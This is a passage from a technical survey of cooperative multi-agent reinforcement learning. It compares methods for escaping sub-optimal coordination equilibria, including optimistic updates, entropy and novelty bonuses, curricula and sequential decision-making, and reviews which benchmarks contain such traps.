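Zhao and colleagues tested OptiMAPPO on the climbing game, though not on Wildlife Rescue. It earned the maximum of 275, while MAPPO and MAVEN earned 175. In the penalty game, it earned the maximum of 250 at every penalty from 0 to −100, while MAPPO fell to 50 once the penalty reached −25. Across all 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and Overcooked, OptiMAPPO beat strong competing methods on 13 and matched them on the other six. On one Overcooked layout, one of HAPPO's agents made all the deliveries, while OptiMAPPO's agents learned to move in a circle and share the work.

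OptiMAPPO learned more slowly than the other methods at first on the robot tasks because its optimistic update discards data with negative advantages. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best policy remains a fixed point of this update, so a team that reaches it can stay there, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a team will reach it. They acknowledge that misleading random rewards can still lead the method to a worse result, and they leave tests of this to future work.

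### Working out what the partner could have done

An agent can be more selective about its optimism if it can tell which results depended on its partners. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the next state for this. In a deterministic environment, once an agent has chosen its own action, only the partners' actions can change what happens next. Their method, MaxMax Q-Learning (MMQ), never sees those actions. Each agent learns as follows:

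1. Two networks predict a low and a high value (the 5th and 95th percentiles) for each coordinate of the next state, given the current state and the agent's own action.
2. The agent samples possible next states from this range, 15 in the main experiments, and adds the one that actually occurred.
3. It estimates the reward and future value of each, assuming that it acts as well as possible afterwards.
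4. It updates its value towards the highest estimate.

The name refers to two maxima, one over next states and one over the agent's own next action. In the full 60-step Wildlife Rescue task, an agent approaching the tiger would value that move as if its partner were coming too. This works only if the range of next states includes one where the partner approaches, and a state produced by a partner's move that occurs less than 5% of the time may fall outside that range.

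Zhu and colleagues tested the method on tasks where two agents had to enter a target area together and paid a penalty if one entered alone. Mean returns over eight seeds were:

| Method | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMQ | −15.7 | −18.0 |
| Hysteretic learners | −19.1 | −50.1 |
| Independent learners | −30.9 | −60.3 |

Hysteretic learning performed nearly as well as MMQ when the penalty was mild but mostly failed when it was larger. On a simulated robot with two agents, MMQ was no better than the strongest competing method. The theory assumes a deterministic environment, although MMQ also outperformed the other methods in a version of one game with random transitions and rewards.

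Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner more information. Their method, OVI, trains a joint value function on the full state and every agent's action, along with an optimistic "instructor" for each agent that estimates the value of its actions assuming its partners cooperate. Together, the instructors produce a suggested joint action. With QMIX, OVI gives more weight to that joint action, and to any that looks better, when fitting the team's value estimate. With QPLEX, it pulls each agent's policy towards its instructor's. The agents do not need the instructors after training.

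In a matrix game with a best reward of 8, both versions of OVI found the optimum, while QMIX stopped at a reward of 6. In a task with eight predators and a penalty for solo captures, QPLEX failed on its own but succeeded with OVI. On six StarCraft maps, OVI clearly outperformed weighted QMIX, but it outperformed plain QPLEX on only three.

The QMIX version of OVI may fail even when its instructors suggest the right joint action. Once they have found the optimum, OVI applies the same weights as weighted QMIX, so it would also move away from the optimum on the payoffs where Tao and colleagues found that weighted QMIX does.

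### Optimism as a taste for risk

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* puts these heuristics on a mathematical footing. It replaces the average value of a state with

V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β Q(s, a))],

where the expectation is over the agents' joint action and β sets the appetite for risk. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. Applied to each action in Wildlife Rescue with a random partner, β = 0.2 gives 6.0 for A, 4.5 for B and 4.3 for C. A comes first whenever β is above about 0.13.

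The formula is optimistic about the agents' actions but averages over the environment's random transitions, so a lucky transition doesn't inflate a value. This requires knowing the joint value Q(s, a). The version in which each agent learns from its own actions assumes deterministic transitions, so lucky transitions can still inflate values when agents learn separately.

The paper also proves that a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of the new objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. (B,B) is therefore still a stationary point, but it is easier to escape. If the partner mixes A and B, the share of A needed to make A the best reply falls from 77% to about 1.8% at β = 1.

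The main test is a small gridworld. Two agents each stand at one of four positions in a ring and can stay or move one step. The best outcome is for both to stand at position 2, but the team loses 10 if one strays to a neighbouring position. Standing together at position 4 earns less but is safer. With exact values, the ordinary update led the agents to spend most of their time at position 4, while the optimistic update led them to position 2.

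In a second task, two agents balance a ball on a table. Over ten seeds, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary learners 167.1. The gap between the first two is smaller than the spread between runs, so this result adds little evidence.

### Making the task easier first

CURO, the curriculum method of Shi and colleagues, changes the reward rather than the learning algorithm. It lowers the penalty for miscoordination, trains the team until it stops improving, and then moves it to the real task. If the team still fails there, CURO repeats the process with a slightly larger starting penalty. It adds no new buffer, but it still relies on old experience, because the team keeps its value function and, where the algorithm uses one, its replay buffer.

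Changing the −30 penalties in Wildlife Rescue to 0 helps some algorithms but not others. Against a random partner, A and C are then worth 3.7 on average and B is worth 4.3, so independent learners still go to (B,B). But an ideal QMIX ranks (A,A) highest, with an error of 8.2 compared with 10.8 for the best fit that favours (B,B). A QMIX team would therefore already be at an equilibrium of the real game when the penalties return.

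QMIX with CURO, which starts training without a penalty, solved both predator–prey tasks, including one that required three predators per capture and that no competing method solved. It also won nearly every battle on the four StarCraft maps with a penalty for lost allies. Without the transferred buffer, early failures on the real task could quickly undo what the team had learned. CURO mainly requires a reward function with an explicit penalty that researchers can adjust.

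### Deciding one at a time

*Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces TAD, a framework in which agents choose one after another during training instead of simultaneously. Each agent sees the earlier agents' choices before making its own, and the reward arrives after the last choice. A single-agent algorithm can then learn the whole sequence.

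In Wildlife Rescue, agent 2 learns to answer A with A, and both B and C with B. Agent 1's actions A, B and C are then worth 11, 7 and 6, the same values that optimism gives. But these values come from agent 2's actual replies, so the learner can still average over random rewards. If (C,C) gave 20 or −10 with equal probability, agent 2 would learn that it averages 5 and would still answer C with B.

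In the second stage, distillation, each agent learns to imitate its part of the sequential policy without seeing the others' choices. Ye and colleagues prove that TAD finds the best joint policy if the single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to do so and every agent observes the full state. The guarantee does not apply when agents have only partial observations.

Their PPO-based version of TAD solved a set of ten matrix games at once, which none of six rival methods did. They also designed a StarCraft map with a known trap. Three agents face several enemies, including a weak unit close by and an explosive one behind it. The agents can avoid the explosion only if all three fire at the explosive unit. If just one switches target, the team kills the weak unit more slowly and gains nothing. The team trained with MAPPO stayed in the trap, while the one trained with TAD escaped after about 4 million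 steps. This is unusually direct evidence of escape in a complex task, though it comes from one map and three seeds.

### Does value factorisation correct itself?

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, drop QMIX's monotonic restriction and argue that training by itself makes the agents' individual favourite actions match the team's best joint action. Their argument concerns a game with one state, fixed payoffs and a single best joint action:

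1. Without the restriction, the network can fit every payoff exactly in infinitely many ways. In some of these fits, the agents' individual favourites form the wrong joint action. The network could store 11 for (A,A), for example, while each agent's own highest value is on B.
2. If the agents explore uniformly, nothing in training favours the right fits over the wrong ones.
3. If the agents mostly act greedily, their values also determine which data they collect. Hu and colleagues argue that every wrong fit then becomes a saddle point, which a small disturbance is enough to leave, and that only the right fits are stable.

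The argument also assumes that each agent has a unique preferred action, the network responds smoothly and fully to changes in the agents' values, and exploration is close to greedy.

The proof of the third step does not hold because it relies on some agent being able to raise the payoff by changing its action, and at (B,B) no agent can. More generally, the training loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, which can't be negative. An exact fit has zero loss, so it is a minimum and can't be a saddle point with a downhill direction.

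The case for self-correction therefore depends on the experiments. In two matrix games, the unrestricted version of QMIX learned the correct payoffs and chose the optimum, worth 12, while ordinary QMIX did not. Neither game is as hard as Wildlife Rescue. In one, all three actions are worth −4 on average against a random partner, so early learning does not pull the agents away from the best action. In the other, agents at the inferior outcome can reach the optimum by changing their actions one at a time, without losing reward.

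The unrestricted version also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football scenarios, but in those tests Hu and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The tests show that the restriction is not always necessary, but not that the method escapes without a bonus.

Tao and colleagues take the opposite view, that making the optimum the only stable point of a single fit, as GVR tries to do, is nearly infeasible. Their own method, Multi-Round Value Factorization, fits the payoffs several times. After each round it replaces every payoff with its gain over the joint action just chosen, or with zero if there is no gain. If the first round ends at (B,B) in Wildlife Rescue, the second round sees this:

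| Gain over 7 | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −30 penalties are gone from this table, and a monotonic function can represent it exactly, so even QMIX's restricted estimate now leads to (A,A). This clip compares rewards with the current convention, whereas OptiMAPPO's compares them with an average that failed attempts have lowered. The method outperformed its rivals on one-step games, predator–prey tasks with penalties for solo captures, and StarCraft. It still needs a reasonable estimate of the reward for (A,A), so the team must have tried the tiger together at least occasionally.

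## What does each method cost in stable cooperation?

An entropy or diversity bonus strong enough to move agents away from a bad convention also acts on good ones. While the bonus is on, it changes the payoffs the agents learn from, and therefore the equilibria. A team that has reached its best joint behaviour may then earn less than the task allows, or leave that behaviour.

### What an entropy bonus does to (A,A)

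If a team already plays (A,A) every time, an entropy bonus at a temperature of 5 moves it to the better of the two equilibria described earlier and lowers its average reward from 11 to 7.9. Most of the loss comes from the 26% of plays in which one agent chooses A and the other chooses C, for a reward of 0.

The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Share of A at the better equilibrium | Average reward there | Average reward at the worse equilibrium |
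|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 97% | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 84% | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 65% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Above about 7.5 | the equilibrium no longer exists | – | below 4.8 |

A weak entropy bonus disrupts the bad convention, (B,B), much more than the good one, (A,A). At a temperature of 1, an agent whose partner plays A picks C about once in 60,000 plays, because C is worth 11 points less than A. At (B,B), C is worth only 1 point less than B, so agents play C 27% of the time. However, this shifts play towards C rather than A. At a temperature of 7, the nominally better equilibrium earns less than the worse one.

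The kind of mistake matters as well as its frequency. By the thresholds worked out earlier, A remains the best reply until the partner slips to C in more than 69% of plays, but C becomes better if the partner slips to B in more than about 23%. Softmax policies rarely slip to B because they avoid actions with very low values, whereas uniform exploration picks B as often as C. If each agent at (A,A) explores uniformly 10% of the time, each still plays A 93% of the time, but the average reward falls to 7.7, which is worse than at a temperature of 5.

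Other bonuses shift equilibria in the same way. With a bonus of more than 11 points for choosing different animals, (A,A) is no longer an equilibrium. PMIC's inferior buffer eventually fills with optimal episodes, which the method then penalises.

### Removing the bonus afterwards

Agents can recover part of the lost reward after training by always playing their most likely action, which Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) call greedification in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. At the better equilibrium, the most likely action is A at every temperature in the table, so greedy play restores the full 11, even for the team that earned 4.4 in training. At the worse equilibrium, it gives (B,B). Forkel and colleagues found that greedy play often made up for the return lost to heavy entropy. In Overcooked, agents from separate training runs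 sometimes cooperated better as the entropy weight rose to 0.5, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1.

Annealing, or cooling, instead lowers the temperature during training. The outcome depends on the peak temperature. If the agents settle at each temperature before the next change, a team that starts at (A,A), heats to 7 and cools returns to (A,A). A team that heats to 10 loses that equilibrium on the way up and cools into (B,B). Heating never helps independent agents move from (B,B) to (A,A) here, since a team that starts at (B,B) returns there whatever the peak.

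*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* finds the same pattern in games with two actions each. Agents with aligned interests that explore enough and then reduce exploration end at the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action does better against a partner who picks at random. In the paper's Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 3 each from hunting stag together and 1.5 each from hunting hares. If only one hunts stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 2. Against a random partner, hunting stag earns 1.5 on average and hunting hares earns 1.75, so hunting hares is risk-dominant. A pair that began by hunting stag together ended up hunting hares, and heavy exploration by just one agent can cause this switch. When the best equilibrium is also risk-dominant, the same procedure reaches it from any starting point.

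*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows that this preference for safe actions depends on the agents' attitude to risk. It models a population whose members revise their actions one at a time, with rare mistakes, and judge payoffs by the risk formula from the previous section. In the Stag Hunt above, a risk-neutral agent hunts stag only if more than 60% of the others do. With a risk appetite of 1, the threshold falls to 22%. Noise leads the population to the better equilibrium at any appetite above about 0.23. This supports combining noise with optimism, although the result concerns simple matrix games without neural networks.

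Exploration can also stabilise cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) gives an example from a social dilemma where players' choices change their environment. An entropy term removes the uncooperative outcome and widens the basin of attraction of the cooperative one. The term keeps cooperative actions in use without increasing their payoff, so players can return to them when conditions favour them.

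### Steering first, cooling second

Noise pushes a team in no chosen direction, so a more targeted push might cost less. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study a policy-gradient method, Meta-MAPG, in which each agent takes account of how its present behaviour will change what everyone learns next. The update is

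F(φ) = v(φ) + λM(φ),

where φ holds all the agents' policy parameters, v is the ordinary policy gradient, M is the correction for future learning and λ is its weight. M has an own-learning part, for the agent's own future updates, and a peer-learning part, for its partners'. At an equilibrium the own-learning part is zero, but the peer-learning part generally isn't.

Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that, near a stable equilibrium, a small correction with weight λ shifts the point where learning settles by an amount proportional to λ. The correction also enlarges the region from which learning is certain to reach that point, provided it pulls towards the target there. To recover the original equilibrium, they switch the correction off or reduce it after the team has entered the right basin. If αₙ is the step size and λₙ the weight at update n, the sum of all the αₙλₙ must be finite while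 the sum of the αₙ is infinite. With αₙ = 1/n, a weight that falls like 1/n satisfies this, but a constant weight or one that falls like 1/log n does not.

In a Stag Hunt, they started pairs from a grid of 441 initial policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the grid and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Removing one part of the correction at a time showed where the gain came from:

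| Update | Stag Hunt | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Full Meta-MAPG | 42% | 37% |

Over 80 runs, pairs that cooled the correction cooperated 42.5% of the time, compared with 41.25% under a constant correction and 31.25% under ordinary policy gradient. The first two figures are too close to tell apart, so the experiment shows that cooling kept the gain here, but not that it is necessary.

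The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. On an Overcooked layout that forces two cooks to cooperate, every method had a median return of zero over 25 runs. Peer-learning had the highest mean, 4.77, but one run with a return of 117 accounts for nearly all of it. When the researchers switched the correction off at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs succeeded. This failure does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to a team that is already in the right basin when cooling starts.

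The method has a further limit for teams with a shared reward. The peer-learning part depends on how much a partner's next update affects the agent's reward. In a Stag Hunt, the players have separate rewards, and an agent gains when its partner moves towards the stag. In a shared-reward team, an update affects both agents' rewards equally, and the partner's own slope is zero at any equilibrium, so the peer-learning part vanishes there. It shifts no equilibria, but it can't push a team out of (B,B) either. In Zhang and colleagues' two-action game, a modest correction of this kind leaves the boundary between the two basins unchanged if the agents adjust their probabilities directly.

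### Noise with a price limit

The Approximate Best Response Algorithm (ABRA; Singh and Brown, 2026) limits how much payoff an agent may sacrifice. One of two agents, chosen at random, looks at its partner's current action. With probability p it plays a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random among the other actions whose payoff is within β of the best.

ABRA's guarantees cover tasks with diminishing returns, in which an agent's contribution shrinks as others contribute more. If the optimum is worth 1, any equilibrium of such a task is worth at least 1/2, and any equilibrium where ABRA settles is worth more than 1/2 + β. More noise (a higher β) therefore rules out more poor equilibria as places to settle. However, a team that reaches the optimum may keep leaving it, and its value can then drop as low as 1/2 − 3β/2. At β = 0.2, ABRA can settle only at equilibria worth more than 0.7, but a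 team that keeps moving around the optimum could momentarily fall to 0.2. Raising p shortens the time the team spends in low-value states.

One of their examples has a poor equilibrium worth 0.51 and an optimum worth 1. An agent loses 0.01 by leaving the poor equilibrium and at least 0.2 by leaving the optimum. With almost no noise, the pair may stay at the poor equilibrium. With a noise level of β = 0.1, it always ends at the optimum. With much more noise, it wanders through every joint action.

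Wildlife Rescue has no diminishing returns, because some combinations are heavily penalised, so the guarantees do not apply. The rule itself still works there, for a team that starts at (B,B):

| Allowed sacrifice β | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Stays at (B,B) |
| From 1 to just under 6 | Wanders among B and C, earning 5 to 7 |
| From 6 to just under 11 | Reaches (A,A) and stays |
| 11 or more | Reaches (A,A) but keeps leaving it |

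In the third row, one agent gives up a point to switch to C. Its partner then gives up 6 to switch from B to A, and the first agent's best reply becomes A. Neither ever plays A against B, because that would lower the reward by 37. The second row is the worst, since the team gives up reward with no chance of reaching the tiger. Choosing β well requires knowing roughly how deep each equilibrium is. The agents must also move one at a time and know what each of their actions would earn against the partner's current action, but most learning teams do neither.

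### When a novelty bonus wears out a meeting point

Rewards for visiting unfamiliar places cause a problem that builds up over training, which the 2025 workshop paper *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* calls coordination de-synchronisation. The paper studies pairs of agents that learn from their own observations and must complete several joint steps in order, such as opening one door together and then another. The team earns no task reward until it completes the last step.

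A lifelong novelty bonus shrinks with the number of visits N to a place, for example as 1/√N. After 10,000 visits, the bonus at the first door is 0.01, compared with 1 for a place the agent has never seen. The agents have to meet at the first door in every episode to reach the second, so the more they explore beyond it, the smaller each agent's bonus for returning. Maps that force agents to backtrack speed up the decay.

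In small gridworlds, the lifelong bonus worked well when the task had a single joint step, and almost as well with two steps and little backtracking, but much worse with two steps and heavy backtracking. Multiplying the lifelong bonus by an episodic bonus, which rewards only the first visit to a place in each episode, kept performance high on all of these maps.

The explanation needs more evidence. The combined bonus at the first door also shrinks as 1/√N over training, so it doesn't restore the agents' motivation to meet there. It may help by removing any reward for lingering or going back and forth within an episode. The tests were preliminary, used only two agents, and let them share their novelty values, although the hypothesis concerns agents that do not communicate.

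### Can training supply all the coordination a team needs?

A team can also stop cooperating well when conditions change after training. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents with no shared information during execution cannot always realign, however well they were trained. They call this the recoverability gap.

In Lee and colleagues' example, N agents each choose one of N lanes. Each agent alone in its lane earns the team 1 point, and each agent in a shared lane loses it c points. If the agents cannot tell themselves apart, the best they can do at their symmetric equilibrium is choose at random. With four agents and c = 1, the team then averages −0.6 points, compared with 4 for a perfect assignment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that giving the agents fixed identities solves this version, because each agent can learn its own lane.

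Identities don't help when the right assignment depends on something no agent can see. In a second version, the correct lanes change every 25 steps. A coordinator that sees the change sends each agent a new lane every k steps, and the agents act on their own in between. The team responds to every change if k is at most 25, but with a larger k it misses some changes and continues with stale assignments. The coordinator is also a new point of failure. In one setting, the team earned 670 with a working coordinator and 432 after losing it.

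Suppose the tiger and the deer in Wildlife Rescue swap values in half the episodes, and the agents can't tell which kind of episode they are in. The best fixed convention then averages 9. No bonus can fix this, but a one-bit signal before the agents choose would raise the average to 11. Settling on (B,B) in the ordinary game is a different problem, since nothing is hidden from the agents. A coordinator could tell them to play A, but only if someone had already discovered that (A,A) was better. Lee and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that a central operator already monitors, such as warehouses and cloud computing. They accept that decentralised execution is the right choice where communication is unreliable or agents depend little on one another.

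### Fixed weights, schedules, adaptive weights and separate policies

Designers can limit how much a bonus disrupts stable cooperation in several ways. The simplest is a fixed weight, though it is also the hardest to choose. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, tested fixed weights on a novelty bonus in a task where eight agents, four on each side, had to pass through a narrow corridor. A weight of 0.1 worked, while 0.02 and 1 gave worse results. PMIC is similarly sensitive to its two weights.

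Their own method, EFXPLORER, has no weight to tune between the two rewards. It maximises novelty on the condition that the team's return does not fall below that of its previous policy. Training alternates between two parts:

1. For each action, the method compares how much better than expected the joint action was for the task with how far the agent's novelty exceeds a budget. The policy update follows whichever is smaller, so novelty counts only when the task is going well enough.
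2. Among recent episodes whose return beats a running reference, the method finds the one with the most novelty and moves the agents' budgets towards it. If no episode qualifies, the budgets stay the same.

The adaptive version did better than budgets fixed at zero, which suppressed exploration, and budgets fixed at the maximum, which disrupted the team's coordination. In the corridor, agents made short detours that reduced their task reward but avoided collisions.

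This protects whatever convention the team already has. At (B,B), an agent that tries A alone does 37 points worse than expected, so the update discourages A however novel it is. The agents avoid this only if they try A together. EFXPLORER is therefore better suited to preventing collapse than to escaping a bad equilibrium. ADER and ADiCo also adapt their settings during training, but ADER does so to divide exploration between agents and ADiCo to find a useful amount of diversity.

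*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ICES, which separates exploration from execution more completely by training two policies per agent. The exploration policy earns a bonus for actions that have a large effect on the predicted state of the whole game, while the execution policy learns only from the team reward. During training, each agent takes the exploration policy's action with a set probability and the execution policy's action otherwise. Each agent discards its exploration policy after training.

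On a football task, ICES won over 60% of games, compared with 40% when the bonus measured the whole team's effect instead of each agent's. Merging the two policies and adding the bonus to the team reward made results worse. Rewards were rare in these tasks, so they test how well agents discover rewards rather than how well they escape a sub-optimal equilibrium.

ICES keeps its bonus out of the team reward, so it doesn't change which joint policies are equilibria of the task. Exploration still affects the data, and a QMIX-style estimate depends on which joint actions the team tries most often. The agents also decide separately when to explore, so at (B,B) they would still rarely try A together.

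| Remedy | Effect on the final equilibrium | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Shifts it for as long as the bonus stays on | The useful range is narrow and varies by task |
| Schedule | Restores the task's own equilibria | Cooling may start in the wrong basin |
| Adaptive weight that protects the return | Stays near the current convention | Protects a bad convention as well |
| Separate exploration policy | Leaves the task's equilibria unchanged | Agents may still explore alone |

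### Telling escape from collapse

The team's return during training is a poor guide, because a successful escape can look like a failure. A team that leaves (B,B) through C passes the unstable randomised equilibrium, where the average reward is only 3.4, less than half of what (B,B) earned. Removing the bonus just after this point lets the team reach 11, while removing it just before sends the team back through C to (B,B). A rule that stopped training whenever the return halved would stop the team at this threshold.

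A practitioner could instead copy the policies at regular intervals and test the copies with the bonus off and every agent playing its most likely action. At a temperature of 7, the better equilibrium earns 4.4 in training and the worse one earns 4.8, but in this test they earn 11 and 7. Continuing to train a copy without the bonus is a stronger test, because it shows whether the new behaviour lasts. If the return settles above the old level, the team has escaped. If it settles at the old level, the old convention has re-formed, and if it settles lower, the bonus has probably left the team in a worse basin.

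It also helps to count joint events rather than individual ones. In Wildlife Rescue, this means counting the episodes in which both agents reach the tiger and those in which only one does. If both counts rise and the first catches up with the second, the agents are learning to move together. If solo attempts rise while joint captures stay rare, the bonus is only producing penalties. In tasks with several joint steps, the warning sign of de-synchronisation is a falling success rate at the first meeting point while agents visit more of the map.

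Taking the median over many runs protects against mistaking one lucky run for escape from a sub-optimal equilibrium, as the Overcooked result shows. The cross-play test that Forkel and colleagues use pairs agents from different runs to check whether the runs share a convention. It doesn't measure whether the convention is good, so teams that have all settled on the deer would pass.

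## Which methods do best on coordination benchmarks?

No family of methods consistently does best across the benchmarks, and most popular benchmarks have no known poor equilibrium for a team to escape. On the few tasks that have one, several methods reach the best joint behaviour while standard learners get stuck. On larger tasks, the ranking of these methods changes from one study to the next.

### Which benchmarks contain a trap?

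A benchmark tests escape only if it contains a worse equilibrium and learners end up there. With a payoff table, researchers can find that equilibrium by hand. Large games have no such table, but researchers could check a trained team by freezing every agent except one, training that agent further, and repeating this for each agent. If any agent raises the team's return, the team had not finished learning. If none can, and another team gets a higher return on the same task, the first team is probably stuck in a worse equilibrium. Studies of StarCraft and football usually report win rates without this check.

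| Benchmark | Known worse equilibrium? | Does it still separate methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing and penalty games | Yes | Yes, though several methods now solve them |
| Predator–prey with a penalty for lone capture | Yes | Yes, more so as the penalty rises |
| Particle tasks | Only in variants such as Wildlife Rescue | Yes |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Not shown | Little when agents see everything, more when they don't |
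| SMAC | Not shown on the standard maps | Only on the harder maps |
| SMACv2 | Not shown | Yes |
| Google Research Football | Not shown | Yes, on corners and full matches |

The clearest results come from the matrix games. On the climbing game, OptiMAPPO reaches the best equilibrium, while MAPPO and MAVEN stop at the inferior one. But these games have two agents and very few actions, so a method can succeed by trying every combination.

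Predator–prey is useful because researchers can turn its trap on or off with a penalty for lone capture attempts. With any such penalty, a team that never attempts capture is at an equilibrium. Without it, agents can keep trying, without losing reward, until they succeed together. Comparing a method's results with and without the penalty, as Tao and colleagues did, therefore shows whether it escapes traps or just learns faster.

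In the particle tasks, simple bodies move on a plane to cover landmarks, chase prey or guide one another with messages. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) used policies trained with MAPPO and independent PPO to test what agents need in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory improved the return in only 43% of the scenarios. The particle tasks were the only group in which every scenario required both memory and coordination. In one of them, a listener learns its goal only through a speaker's narrow message channel, and memory raised the return by 14.8 points.

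The audit does not test for traps, however. One of its measures records how far agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other beyond what their observations explain. A team that always catches the deer and a team that always catches the tiger both score zero, because neither ever varies its actions.

Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. *AgentMixer* reports that earlier methods are already near-optimal on it when every agent sees the full state, so that study let each agent see only its own part of the robot. This made the four-legged robot much harder to control, because the agents moving its legs have similar observations and struggle to work out what the whole body is doing. The difficulty there comes from missing information, and nobody has shown that the standard robot tasks have an inferior equilibrium that holds learners back.

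In SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. Many studies had reported near-optimal results on it by 2023, according to *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The easier maps now do little to distinguish methods. On 3s5z, *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates of 94.1% for MAPPO, 92.4% for QMIX and 89.3% for PMIC. On the harder corridor map, PMIC won 61.2%, MAPPO 54.8% and QMIX 48.2%.

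Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 after finding that a team could win many of the original SMAC maps with a plan that ignored what the agents saw. SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, and it is still hard for standard methods. In a five-against-five SMACv2 battle, MAPPO won 47.5% of the time and QMIX 36.8%. The original maps remain in use alongside their replacements. For example, *MARPO* (Wu, Gan et al., 2026) tests its method on SMAC, SMACv2, a harder variant called SMAC-Hard, and football.

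Only one StarCraft map in this literature has a deliberate, analysed trap, which Ye and colleagues built around an explosive enemy. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for losing allies that also makes StarCraft harder for several methods, but they did not show that the failed teams were at an equilibrium.

Google Research Football ranges from short attacks to full matches. Song and colleagues trained seven algorithms on it with five seeds each:

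| Scenario | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Three attackers against one defender and a keeper | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| Corner kick | 20.0% | 71.0% |
| Full match, 11 a side | 0% | 59.7% |

The short attacks are largely solved, but methods still differ on corners and full matches. These gaps may reflect other differences between the algorithms, though. The zeros in full matches all come from QMIX and QPLEX, and the Multi-Agent Transformer, which does best on corners, is the only method that coordinates the agents centrally during play.

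### Has anyone compared the families directly?

No study published from 2023 to 2026 appears to test superior and inferior buffers, entropy bonuses, diversity bonuses and optimistic learning under one protocol, or to compare PMIC with HASAC or an optimistic learner. Researchers have instead compared these families of methods in pairs, usually when introducing their own method.

Li and Zhu's 2025 tests of TEE come closest to comparing buffers with diversity bonuses. PMIC scored slightly higher than MAVEN, which rewards team-level diversity, on all three tasks described earlier. It scored higher than EOI, which rewards agent-level diversity, on both StarCraft maps but lower in Pac-Men. PMIC scored below plain MAPPO on all three tasks, so these results do not favour any of the older methods.

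Yu and colleagues added PMIC's reward to MAPPO and compared the result with MAPPO alone on six StarCraft maps, using five seeds per map. PMIC averaged slightly worse, at 69.4% against 73.3%, and was ahead only on the corridor map. No one has identified a trap on these maps. Yu and colleagues were testing PMIC as a rival to their own method, MAGIC, which rewards agents for affecting their teammates' future when the team's result is better than expected.

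*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested PMIC on the particle tasks, with MADDPG as the base algorithm. The paper's own method, SCIC, earned more reward than PMIC on a landmark-covering task and matched it on another. None of these tasks is known to trap agents in a sub-optimal equilibrium.

Son and colleagues compared their method, EFXPLORER, with the entropy-based HASAC, the diversity-based DiCo, and COIN, which rewards influence and curiosity. EFXPLORER achieved higher returns than all three across particle tasks, simulated physical tasks and StarCraft-like battles. The researchers attribute the other methods' lower returns to bonuses that came to dominate learning and disrupted teammates.

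*Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, holds part of the algorithm constant. It introduces EMAX, which gives each agent several value estimates and makes it try promising actions on which the estimates disagree. Schäfer and colleagues argue that disagreement marks situations where the result depends on a partner. Over 21 shared-reward tasks, EMAX improved on independent Q-learners by 60%, on VDN by 47% and on QMIX by 538%. The comparison also included the diversity methods MAVEN and CDS.

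*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares optimistic exploration with uniform random actions, a noise-based method and an intrinsic reward, all using QMIX. This tests exploration better than comparing complete algorithms does, but the comparison doesn't include a method with superior and inferior trajectory buffers.

HASAC achieved the best result on 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks, which include robots, battles, football and simulated aircraft. On the eight StarCraft maps, Liu and colleagues compared it with MAPPO, HAPPO, HATRPO, QMIX and FOP, none of which adds a diversity bonus, optimistic updates or sorted buffers.

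The table gives an informative test for each family, with preference for tasks that have a known inferior outcome:

| Family | Benchmark | Opponents | Seeds | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
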